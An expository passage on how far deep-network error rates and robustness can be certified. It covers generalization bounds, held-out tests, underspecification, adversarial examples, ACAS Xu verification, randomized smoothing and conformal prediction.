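Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used this approach in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* to obtain what they believe were the first informative bounds for trained networks with more weights than examples. They suspected that training succeeds when it finds a large region of weights that all work nearly equally well. A distribution spread over such a region doesn't have to specify the weights precisely, so its KL divergence can be small. They searched for the region by starting from the trained weights and minimising the bound. On a two-class version of MNIST, their bounds on the error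 were between 16% and 22%, while held-out digits gave a bound of about 3%. The guarantee covers a network that draws new random weights for every prediction, not the original network.

In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues applied compression bounds to language models. According to Bazinet and colleagues, Lotfi's team confined training to a small add-on with few adjustable numbers, then rounded those numbers and encoded them compactly. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, point out that the bound applies to the compressed model, which may behave differently from the one people use.

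### Bounds for unmodified networks

Bazinet and colleagues bound the original network's error by measuring how often it disagrees with the compressed model. If the original network is wrong on an image, either the compressed model is wrong too or the two give different answers. The original's error is therefore at most the compressed model's error plus the rate of disagreement, which researchers can estimate using unlabelled images. The same argument works with any other model that has a good error bound of its own.

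For a CIFAR10 network with a test error of 5.84%, a PAC-Bayes substitute gave an error bound of 28.1% at 99% confidence, and a compressed substitute gave 35.1%. The best result, 17.4%, came from a substitute trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, which is effectively a held-out test. The PAC-Bayes and compressed substitutes also began with ordinary training on half or more of the training images, and the compressed one improved little, if at all, after that. Much of the strength of these bounds comes from images not used in the first stage of training.

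Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the error on CIFAR10's 10,000 labelled test images gives an even tighter bound of 7.4% at the same confidence. The disagreement method could be worth using where unlabelled images are plentiful and labels are expensive.

Than and Phan report bounds for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks with up to 645 million weights. They divide the images into 200 regions and add an allowance to the training error. A large network with an error of 20.3% on the validation images, ImageNet's usual test set, gets a bound of 30.0%. But the theorem can't be correct for trained networks, so these bounds don't provide the guarantee that earlier researchers had been unable to give.

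The allowance depends on the number of training images and their distribution among the regions, but not on the network. With the best choice of regions, it is 26.5 points. Zhang and colleagues' random-label network had a training error of 4.8% on the same images, so the theorem would limit its true error to about 31%, with at least 95% confidence, but its error on new images was 99.9%. The proof goes wrong in a step that holds the trained network fixed and still treats its training images as fresh draws from the population. They aren't fresh, because training fitted the weights to them. The step would be sound for a network chosen without looking at the images, but Hoeffding's inequality would then give a margin of only 0.1 points. The 30 bounds happen to lie above the networks' measured errors, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for the next network.

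### Bounds for language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is usually measured in bits, and is −log₂ *p* if the model gave the correct token a probability of *p*. GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so giving them all equal probability would result in a loss of 15.62 bits per token.

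Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, obtain a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small. For Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing. They average each model's predictions with a uniform guess so that the loss can't be infinite. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a fixed dictionary. The bound is the sum of the model's loss when it runs on this rewritten activity, the difference between that version and the original, and an allowance that depends on how many dictionary features the text activates.

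For GPT-2 Small, the rewritten model's loss is about 7.4 bits and the allowance for features is about 7. The text activated 24,399 of the 24,576 features in the dictionary, and the allowance would be practically the same if it had activated all of them. The figure of 14.84 bits is better than guessing, but it is weak evidence that language models work well on new text because they use few features, which is what the method is supposed to show.

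The calculation also uses 70,000 held-out passages. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality to the frozen model on those passages would give a tighter bound. The margin would be less than 0.1 bits, which puts the bound for GPT-2 Small below 8 bits. They argue that such a bound treats the model as a black box and does not explain why it works.

When people adapt a language model by rewriting its prompt, the weights stay fixed and a PAC-Bayes bound only has to account for the choice of prompt. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, used a language model to set the prior, so that natural wording got a higher probability. On a task of recognising hate speech, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a test error of 11% and a bound of 47%, at 90% confidence. A long prompt that listed race, religion and other characteristics had a lower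 training error but a bound of 163%, partly because its wording was much less probable and the search had tried it on fewer examples.

### What a held-out test can certify

ImageNet has 50,000 validation images. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.55 percentage points to any network's error on them. The network with a measured error of 20.3% therefore has a bound of 20.9%, regardless of how many weights it has. Covering all 30 of Than and Phan's networks at once requires a margin of 0.8 points.

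Researchers have compared designs on ImageNet's validation set for years, so the true margin is probably somewhat wider, as Scorzato's warning about popular datasets implies. A company that collects 50,000 new images and uses them once doesn't have this problem.

Training-data bounds remain useful for research into why networks generalise, and they let engineers train on every labelled example. They are a poor substitute for a test set when engineers need to certify an error rate. The scorecard's useful training margin is an advantage over deep networks, but in practice it only means that the lender doesn't have to set aside some loans as a test set.

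We can therefore certify a deep network's average error rate under the same assumptions about the data as a classical model's. If classical models are more predictable, it must be because people can foresee more about which cases the models get wrong, why, and what will happen when conditions change.

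## Image classifiers with equal scores and different failures

Two networks can have the same certified error rate and still make different mistakes. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet's photographs to measure how much the mistakes differ. Between runs they changed only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, such as a network's starting weights.

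The 50 networks were almost equally accurate on ImageNet's validation images, so Hoeffding's inequality gives them all nearly the same error bound, about 24.7% at 95% confidence. The researchers then tested the networks on two other sets of images. ImageNet-C contains the same validation images degraded by software, for example with blur or artificial snow. ObjectNet contains new photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The researchers also tested 30 versions of BiT, a larger network first trained on a much bigger collection of images. These versions differed only in the random choices made during the final stage of training.

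| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation | BiT: average accuracy | BiT: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation images | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 55.5% | 0.8 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points | 46.2% | 1.9 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points | 51.5% | 0.8 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points | 72.3% | 0.2 points |
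| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points | 52.0% | 0.5 points |

On pixelated images, the ResNet-50 accuracies varied more than 20 times as much as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images was not a useful predictor of accuracy on degraded ones, because the correlation was too weak to distinguish from zero for each kind of degradation.

The networks also differed on individual ordinary images. Two ResNet-50s typically gave different answers on 16% of the validation images, and each was wrong on about 24%. Up to a third of one network's mistakes could therefore be on images that the other got right. On ObjectNet, where average accuracy hardly depended on the seed, two networks disagreed on 51% of the images, though both may have been wrong on some of these.

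### Many models that fit equally well

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Held-out scores can't distinguish these models, so which one training produces depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed.

One of their illustrations is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* that a person stays infectious. At first, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so early case counts reveal that difference but not β and *D* separately. A β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a *D* of 2 days. At the peak of the epidemic, 30% of the population is ill with the first pair of values and less than 5% with the second.

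The classifier that used snow to recognise bears had a different problem. When a misleading clue improves predictions on the training data, training encourages every network to use it, so they should all share the defect. Underspecified networks can have different defects even when their data and design are identical, so an engineer who retrains a network on the same photographs can't assume that it will pass the stress tests the earlier one passed.

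The problem also affects classifiers meant for practical use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions varied more in accuracy on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on images from familiar types, although there were only 287 images from the new type. In two versions the researchers compared closely, the stated probabilities were about equally reliable on the four familiar camera types but differed clearly in reliability on the new one.

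Linear models can be underspecified too. Geneticists predict some traits by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Some variants nearly always occur together, so geneticists group them into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of the pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants from the clusters. The models did about equally well on British test subjects, but their accuracy varied far more on people whom the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the two results was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order both times. Scorzato's point that the data determine the best coefficients uniquely applies only after someone has chosen the features. The ambiguity is easier to find in a linear model, though, because an analyst can list the features and see which ones are nearly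 interchangeable.

### Tiny changes that flip the answer

Unlike pixelation and blur, some changes to an image are designed to fool a particular network. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used an optimisation algorithm to adjust all the pixels together, looking for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. They succeeded with every image they tried on every network they studied. For AlexNet, the average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

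These adversarial examples are very hard to find by chance. On handwritten digits, an average change of 0.065 made a network with two hidden layers misclassify every training image, while random noise almost five times as strong made it misclassify only 4.3% of them. A test set of ordinary or even noisy images is therefore unlikely to reveal the weakness.

Some adversarial examples made for one network also fool others. Those made for one two-layer network fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time, and those made for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Some examples even fooled networks trained on entirely different images. So the weakness is not just an accident of one training run, although many of the examples are specific to one network.

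Small changes to an image can also make a linear classifier misclassify it. Szegedy and colleagues found that this took an average change of 0.062, about the same as the network's 0.065. Strongly penalizing large weights raised the linear classifier's average to 0.14, but it then misclassified 20% of the test digits.

### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain the weakness of linear classifiers with simple arithmetic. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every input with a positive weight by ε and lower every input with a negative weight by ε, or to do the reverse. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction. With *n* inputs and an average weight size of *m*, the score moves by:

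ε × *m* × *n*

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If each weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and the attacker changes each input by one brightness level, or 1/255, the score moves by 5.9. In a logistic regression, that is enough to raise a probability from 5% to 95%. With ten inputs and the same weights, the score would move by only 0.0004.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. When all *n* weights are equally large, the typical effect of random changes grows with √*n*, while the effect of the attacker's changes grows with *n*, so the attacker's changes have √*n* times the effect. The ratio is about 3 for a scorecard with ten inputs, 28 for a handwritten digit with 784 pixels and 388 for the photograph. Making all the weights smaller wouldn't change these ratios. An example is truly adversarial only if the correct answer also stays the same. According to the textbook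 *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), this is possible when an input is further from the true boundary between the classes than from the classifier's boundary.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction for the classifier. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits.

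A linear model's vulnerability to input changes is easy to calculate. If each input changes by at most ε, the score changes by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Any case whose score is further than that from the threshold is safe from such changes. Deep networks have no such simple formula, although specialised software can prove some of them safe within stated limits.

Goodfellow and colleagues believe that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier. They calculated how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, then changed every pixel's value by a fixed amount in the direction that increased it. This made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training a larger version with such images included reduced the error rate on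 them to 17.9%, but the average confidence of its wrong answers was still 81.4%.

The success of such a simple attack supports the linear explanation, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against it. Many deep networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and the explanation assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. In the networks examined, they lay on different pieces, and the adversarial direction crossed more pieces than a random one did. The explanation can still be useful, because a network can respond in a roughly linear way across many pieces, but the arithmetic that is exact for linear models is only an approximation for deep networks.

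### A theorem about unstable networks

A linear model with many inputs can't avoid this weakness, but a deep network might, because a large enough one can represent almost any rule. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2025) proves that training can fail to find a stable network even when one exists.

Their theorem covers tasks with two classes and at least two inputs, each between 0 and 1. The networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. The engineer fixes the number and width of the layers in advance, and the training and validation examples are i.i.d. There must also be enough examples for the size of the network. For certain labelling rules and certain populations, three things are then true with high probability:

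- Some network of the chosen size labels every training and validation example correctly.
- For every network of that size, one tiny change to at most two inputs causes errors on several of those examples. The theorem lets the engineer choose the number of errors in advance and then states how many examples are necessary.
- Another network, whose size depends on the data, labels all the examples correctly and continues to do so when the inputs change slightly.

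In the proof, the correct class depends only on the first input and alternates between 0 and 1 in stripes that become thinner towards zero. In the data, the class 1 examples have a tiny amount, δ, added to their second input. A network can label every example correctly just by checking for δ. But if δ is subtracted from the second input, this network puts all the class 1 examples in class 0, although their correct labels haven't changed.

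The network would have to fit the stripes to avoid this shortcut, but a ReLU network of fixed size can fit only a limited number of them. Along a straight line, its output is made up of straight pieces, and the maximum number of pieces is found by adding one to the width of each hidden layer and multiplying the results. With enough examples, the data cover more stripes than the network has pieces.

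Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no training method can solve the problem while the network's size stays fixed, and that more data won't help. That is correct for these special tasks, but the theorem requires the number of examples to be at least a constant times the product of the widths (each plus one) raised to the power of 1.5. That power is about a million for two hidden layers of 100 units and about 10^30 for ten such layers, while ImageNet has 1.3 million training images. The guaranteed stability of the alternative network is also slight, because the change it is guaranteed to tolerate shrinks by a factor of 10,000 when the number of examples grows tenfold. The theorem shows that a perfect score, even on a very large test set, doesn't guarantee stability, but it leaves open whether some accurate classifiers of photographs are stable.

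### The ImageNet retest

Average accuracy is much more regular than these results might suggest. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same site, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed each object.

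Every network did worse on the new images. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking hardly changed, and a simple formula predicted the new accuracies well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

For a network that scored 78.3% on the old test, the formula predicts 66.7%, and the actual figure was 67.0%.

Recht and colleagues think the networks scored lower on the new test because its images were harder. If researchers' repeated use of the old test images had caused the drop, the newest networks should have lost the most, but each extra point on the old test came with slightly more than one extra point on the new one. Recht and colleagues can't exclude a loss from this reuse that affected every network equally.

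To test this, they made two more sets from the same pool of photographs. Average accuracy was only 3.2 points below the original on images that a larger share of the workers had picked, and 2.1 points above it on the images that workers had picked most often. All three sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the hardest and the easiest.

Such details matter far more than the statistical margin. Applied to the results on the original validation images, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the best network's error at about 17.7%, but the network misclassified 27.8% of the new images. The bound was valid only for images selected in the same way as the originals, and even researchers who tried to repeat that selection didn't quite succeed.

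Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why the ranking persisted. Each network has a skill *s*, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A network's accuracy is Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If harder images change μ and σ, every network's accuracy falls, but the order stays the same. The model assumes that all networks find the same images difficult. The researchers don't claim that it is the true explanation, and the disagreements between the 50 ResNets suggest that it is at best partly true.

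### Accuracy before and after a shift

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found a similar pattern in satellite images, wildlife photographs and several variants of ImageNet and CIFAR10. Networks that were more accurate before a shift in the data were usually more accurate after it, whatever their design or amount of training data. The correlation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for images of tissue from different hospitals.

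The trend Recht and colleagues found is compatible with the results for the 50 ResNets. They compared networks whose original accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%, so random differences of a few points hardly affected the trend. But the trend doesn't help an engineer choose between two networks with the same score.

Recent work confirms the regularity for some shifts. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which alters images by gradually increasing amounts, finds that larger networks lose less accuracy, and that their higher accuracy on ordinary images explains the advantage. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) reports a modest exception, in which networks trained to imitate another network improved on shifted images by less than the trend predicted. The paper warns that its 24 networks were too similar in accuracy to establish the trend reliably.

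Other researchers argue that the regularity depends on which shifts people test. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a network that has seen cows on grass and camels on sand may classify any animal on grass as a cow. A fair test of this weakness needs cows on sand. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks lack such cases, so a network loses little accuracy by relying on a shortcut such as the background. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that when the training labels contain errors and the inputs include many irrelevant features, the correlation can even become negative, meaning that networks with higher accuracy before the shift tend to have lower accuracy after it.

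*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined data from several sources in which the link between source and label changes. Accuracy on the worst-served group before the change didn't predict accuracy on the worst-served group afterwards, though with only five training runs, the study could have missed a moderate correlation. The size of the change did strongly predict accuracy on the worst-served group afterwards.

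Even when the correlation holds for a whole test set, it can fail for large parts of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method that searches shifted test sets for groups of examples on which the correlation fails. They report that the examples in each group have a recognisable theme, which makes it less likely that the search found the groups by chance. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at another, although their average performance there was high.

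Engineers may be able to predict average accuracy in new conditions without labelling new images. One method has several networks classify the new images and estimates accuracy from how often they agree. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), its estimates had rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 with true accuracy on two shifted datasets. *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (2026) uses statistics of a model's internal structure. Across 116 models, these statistics identified the more robust of two similar models in 92% of comparisons. But the paper chose a different statistic for each type of model, and most types included only a few models, so the success rate may be lower for new types.

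Both methods predict averages or rankings, not which images a network will get wrong. A network could still be safe to use if it recognised unfamiliar images and passed them to a person, but a high test score is a poor guide to this ability. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image classifiers and found that how well a method detected unfamiliar images depended heavily on which network it was used with. Detection generally improved with accuracy, but sophisticated training that raised accuracy further sometimes made detection worse.

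## Proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

A test set contains only a sample of the inputs a network might receive, and adversarial examples show how much it can miss. For some small networks, a computer can prove that no input in a given range causes a specified failure. Researchers have studied such proofs most closely on ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

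ACAS Xu's designers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined a prototype with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. The prototype has one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose safe vertical separation.

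Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and only five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and selects the one with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had failed, and all were independent random samples of real traffic, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about two in a million. There could still be a small region of inputs where the advice was always wrong.

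### How a solver checks every input

A ReLU unit is either "on", passing its weighted sum along unchanged, or "off", outputting zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and a standard algorithm called the simplex method can determine whether any input in a range violates a given property. A solver can therefore check each combination of states. If it finds no violation, the property is proved. Otherwise, engineers have a specific input that causes the failure.

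A network with two units is small enough to check by hand. Its input is *x*. Unit 1 receives *x*, unit 2 receives −*x*, and the output is the sum of what the two units produce. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1, so the solver looks for an output above 1:

- Unit 1 on, unit 2 off: *x* is between 0 and 1 and the output is *x*, which is at most 1.
- Unit 1 off, unit 2 on: *x* is between −1 and 0 and the output is −*x*, which is at most 1.
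- Both on or both off: *x* can only be 0, and so is the output.

No combination allows a violation, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

With 300 units there are 2^300 combinations, a 91-digit number. Katz and colleagues avoid most of them with an algorithm that starts from a wrong answer and repairs it. Suppose someone claims that the output of the two-unit network is always below 0.5 when *x* is between 0 and 1. The solver looks for an output of at least 0.5, starting with every value at zero:

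1. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two units, so the solver raises unit 1's output to 0.5.
3. A ReLU can't output 0.5 when it receives 0, so the solver raises what unit 1 receives to 0.5.
4. Unit 1 receives *x*, so *x* must be 0.5. Unit 2 then receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0.

Everything is now consistent, and *x* = 0.5 disproves the claim. The solver never had to check the on and off states separately, which it does only for a unit it has already repaired five times.

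The solver also tracks the range of values each unit can receive. If *x* is between 0.2 and 1, for example, unit 1 must be on and unit 2 must be off, so the solver doesn't need to split either one. In the aircraft networks, splitting about 10% of the units often determined the state of all the others.

### What the solver proved

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on many of the networks and some on just one.

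| Property | Networks | Result | Hours for settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 |
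| 4. Slower intruder straight ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
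| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable because the property itself was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may continue to recommend a turn when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real fault in the network, whose output differed from the lookup table on that input. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and the researchers expected retraining to correct it.

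A proof that a property holds throughout a region doesn't need an i.i.d. assumption, because the property holds however often aircraft meet in that region. But the proof covers only that region. For property 3, "straight ahead and approaching" means an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft, with both aircraft above stated speeds. The proof doesn't cover an intruder at 1,400 feet. It also applies only to the exact weights that the solver checked, so engineers have to repeat it after retraining.

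These properties also do not establish that the aircraft will avoid each other, which depends on what happens after each piece of advice, as the aircraft turn and the network receives new measurements. Sasaki et al.'s report on a 2026 competition for verifying complete control systems distinguishes this closed-loop problem from checking a network by itself.

### The reach of current tools

Verification has become much faster since 2017. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found violations in the other 47.

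The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits on the units' outputs, layer by layer, and splits the problem only when those limits are too loose to give an answer. Its results on some of the benchmarks were:

| Network | Weights | Cases | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGG16, for ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of small image | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
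| Classifiers for 100 kinds of small image | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |

The cases in the last three rows are harder than average, because the designers removed images that a basic method could settle. Even so, the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, contain operations more complicated than ReLUs, and the ones in the contest were hard to verify despite being tiny. The VGG16 result is impressive for such a large network, but each case concerns changes to a single photograph, and some allow only one pixel to change.

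The size of the input region also affects how long a proof takes. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues needed six seconds to prove that small changes couldn't alter the advice. When they allowed changes ten times as large, the proof took four hours. They also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast for every network would also provide fast methods for a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Better tools can speed up many useful cases, but some will probably remain slow.

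### Errors in the proofs

Computers round numbers, which can invalidate a proof. The 2017 solver used rounded arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one in a million, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these steps don't guarantee a correct result. The network also rounds its calculations when it runs, but many verification methods assume exact arithmetic.

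In the 2025 contest, some inputs violated a property on one computer but not on another. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a violating input must lie exactly within the permitted range. If its output misses the required limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the input doesn't count as refuting another tool's proof. The organisers describe the rule as a compromise, because the result in a borderline case can still depend on how a computer runs the network.

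Verifiers can also have ordinary software bugs. One 2025 benchmark consisted of 50 cases, each with a violation hidden by the designers. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had built the benchmark, found all 50, but two other tools wrongly claimed to have proved that there was no violation in 12 and 18 of the cases. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on that input, but they mostly have to trust a reported proof. Kaulen and colleagues hope that the contest will eventually require proofs that can be checked. Such proofs may become more important as AI writes more of the tools. The runner-up in 2026 was a verifier that its developers created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent.

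### Adding noise to large classifiers

When a network is too large for a solver, engineers can build a more stable classifier from it by adding random noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, run the network on many noisy copies of an image and use the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common answer has probability *p* and the runner-up has probability *q*, the answer can't change as long as the image moves by less than:

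*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and *R* is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With σ = 0.5, *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

The formula holds for any network because it is based on the worst case. Suppose there are two classes, and the network assigns a share *p* of the noisy copies to the first. Changing the image shifts all the copies by the same distance *d*. No network with the same *p* loses more of its share than a linear one whose flat boundary is at right angles to the shift. The linear network's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ), which stays above one half as long as *d* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

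The guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate *p* and *q* exactly for a deep network. Engineers estimate them from a sample of noisy copies, so the radius is correct only with a chosen level of confidence. This confidence applies to the random noise, which the engineers generate themselves, so the images don't have to be i.i.d.

The noise makes images harder to classify, as the results on ImageNet show:

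| Radius | Noise (σ) | Accuracy on unchanged images | Correct and guaranteed within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The ordinary ResNet-50s that D'Amour and colleagues trained were about 76% accurate. The guarantee comes with lower accuracy and covers only small changes to an image. A radius of 1.0 allows one pixel value to go from black to white, or 1,000 values to change by 8 brightness levels each. Spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the change is less than one level per value. The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same within the radius, so a new image can have a large radius and a wrong answer.

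### No formula for a pedestrian

Engineers can state the ACAS Xu properties mathematically because the inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. They can write "the intruder is straight ahead" as a few inequalities. Nobody can do this for "the image contains a pedestrian". *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a specification language with a term pedestrian(x), which is true when x really is a pedestrian. The term isn't defined over pixels, so a solver can't use it to search for pedestrians that a network would miss.

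Most proofs about image classifiers therefore start from a photograph that a person has labelled, and show that small changes to its pixels don't change the classifier's answer. They don't cover new photographs, such as one of a different pedestrian in a different place and different clothes.

One VNN-COMP benchmark gets around this with a second network that generates camera images from the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A solver can then check whether the first network estimates the distance correctly across a range of these five inputs. In 2025 three tools settled all 21 such cases, but the results apply only to images that the second network can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

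Bensalem and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing zero failures is infeasible in practice for learning systems because their surroundings are too uncertain. The ACAS Xu proofs avoid this uncertainty because they cover only the network's response to five numbers, which the sensors have already extracted from the surroundings. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network can satisfy every proved property and still give dangerous advice.

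For the whole system, Bensalem and colleagues aim for a statistical guarantee like the credit scorecard's, an upper limit on the error rate that holds with a stated confidence. They think even this will require a separate component to check the network while it runs, and they have not yet worked out the full derivation.

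## An image classifier that reports a set of possible answers

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed in the late 1990s, produces a set of labels instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set will be correct. If an engineer asks for 90% coverage, the set will contain the true label for at least 90% of new images on average. The method works with any model, including a deep network, because it uses only the model's outputs. A proof that small pixel changes can't alter a classifier's answer gives no such guarantee, since the answer could be wrong to begin with.

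### The split method

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. It needs a trained network and a calibration set, which might be 1,000 labelled images that the network never saw in training. For each image, the network gives every possible label a probability. To get 90% coverage, the engineer then takes three steps:

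1. Score each calibration image by subtracting the probability of its true label from 1. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 1,000 scores and take the 901st smallest as the cut-off.
3. For a new image, calculate the score that each possible label would have if it were the true one, and return every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With *n* calibration images and a permitted miss rate of α, the position of the cut-off is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here, 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, so the cut-off is at position 901.

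The proof uses the score of the new image's true label, which is not yet known. If the new image comes from the same population as the calibration images, this score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,001 scores. The set includes the true label whenever this score is among the lowest 901, which happens with probability 901/1,001, or just over 90%. Ties can only raise this probability.

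The proof doesn't depend on how the network works or how good it is. A bad network still reaches 90% coverage, but its sets are too large to be useful. If the scores were random noise, each label would have about a 90% chance of being included in the set, so a classifier with ImageNet's 1,000 labels would return about 900 of them.

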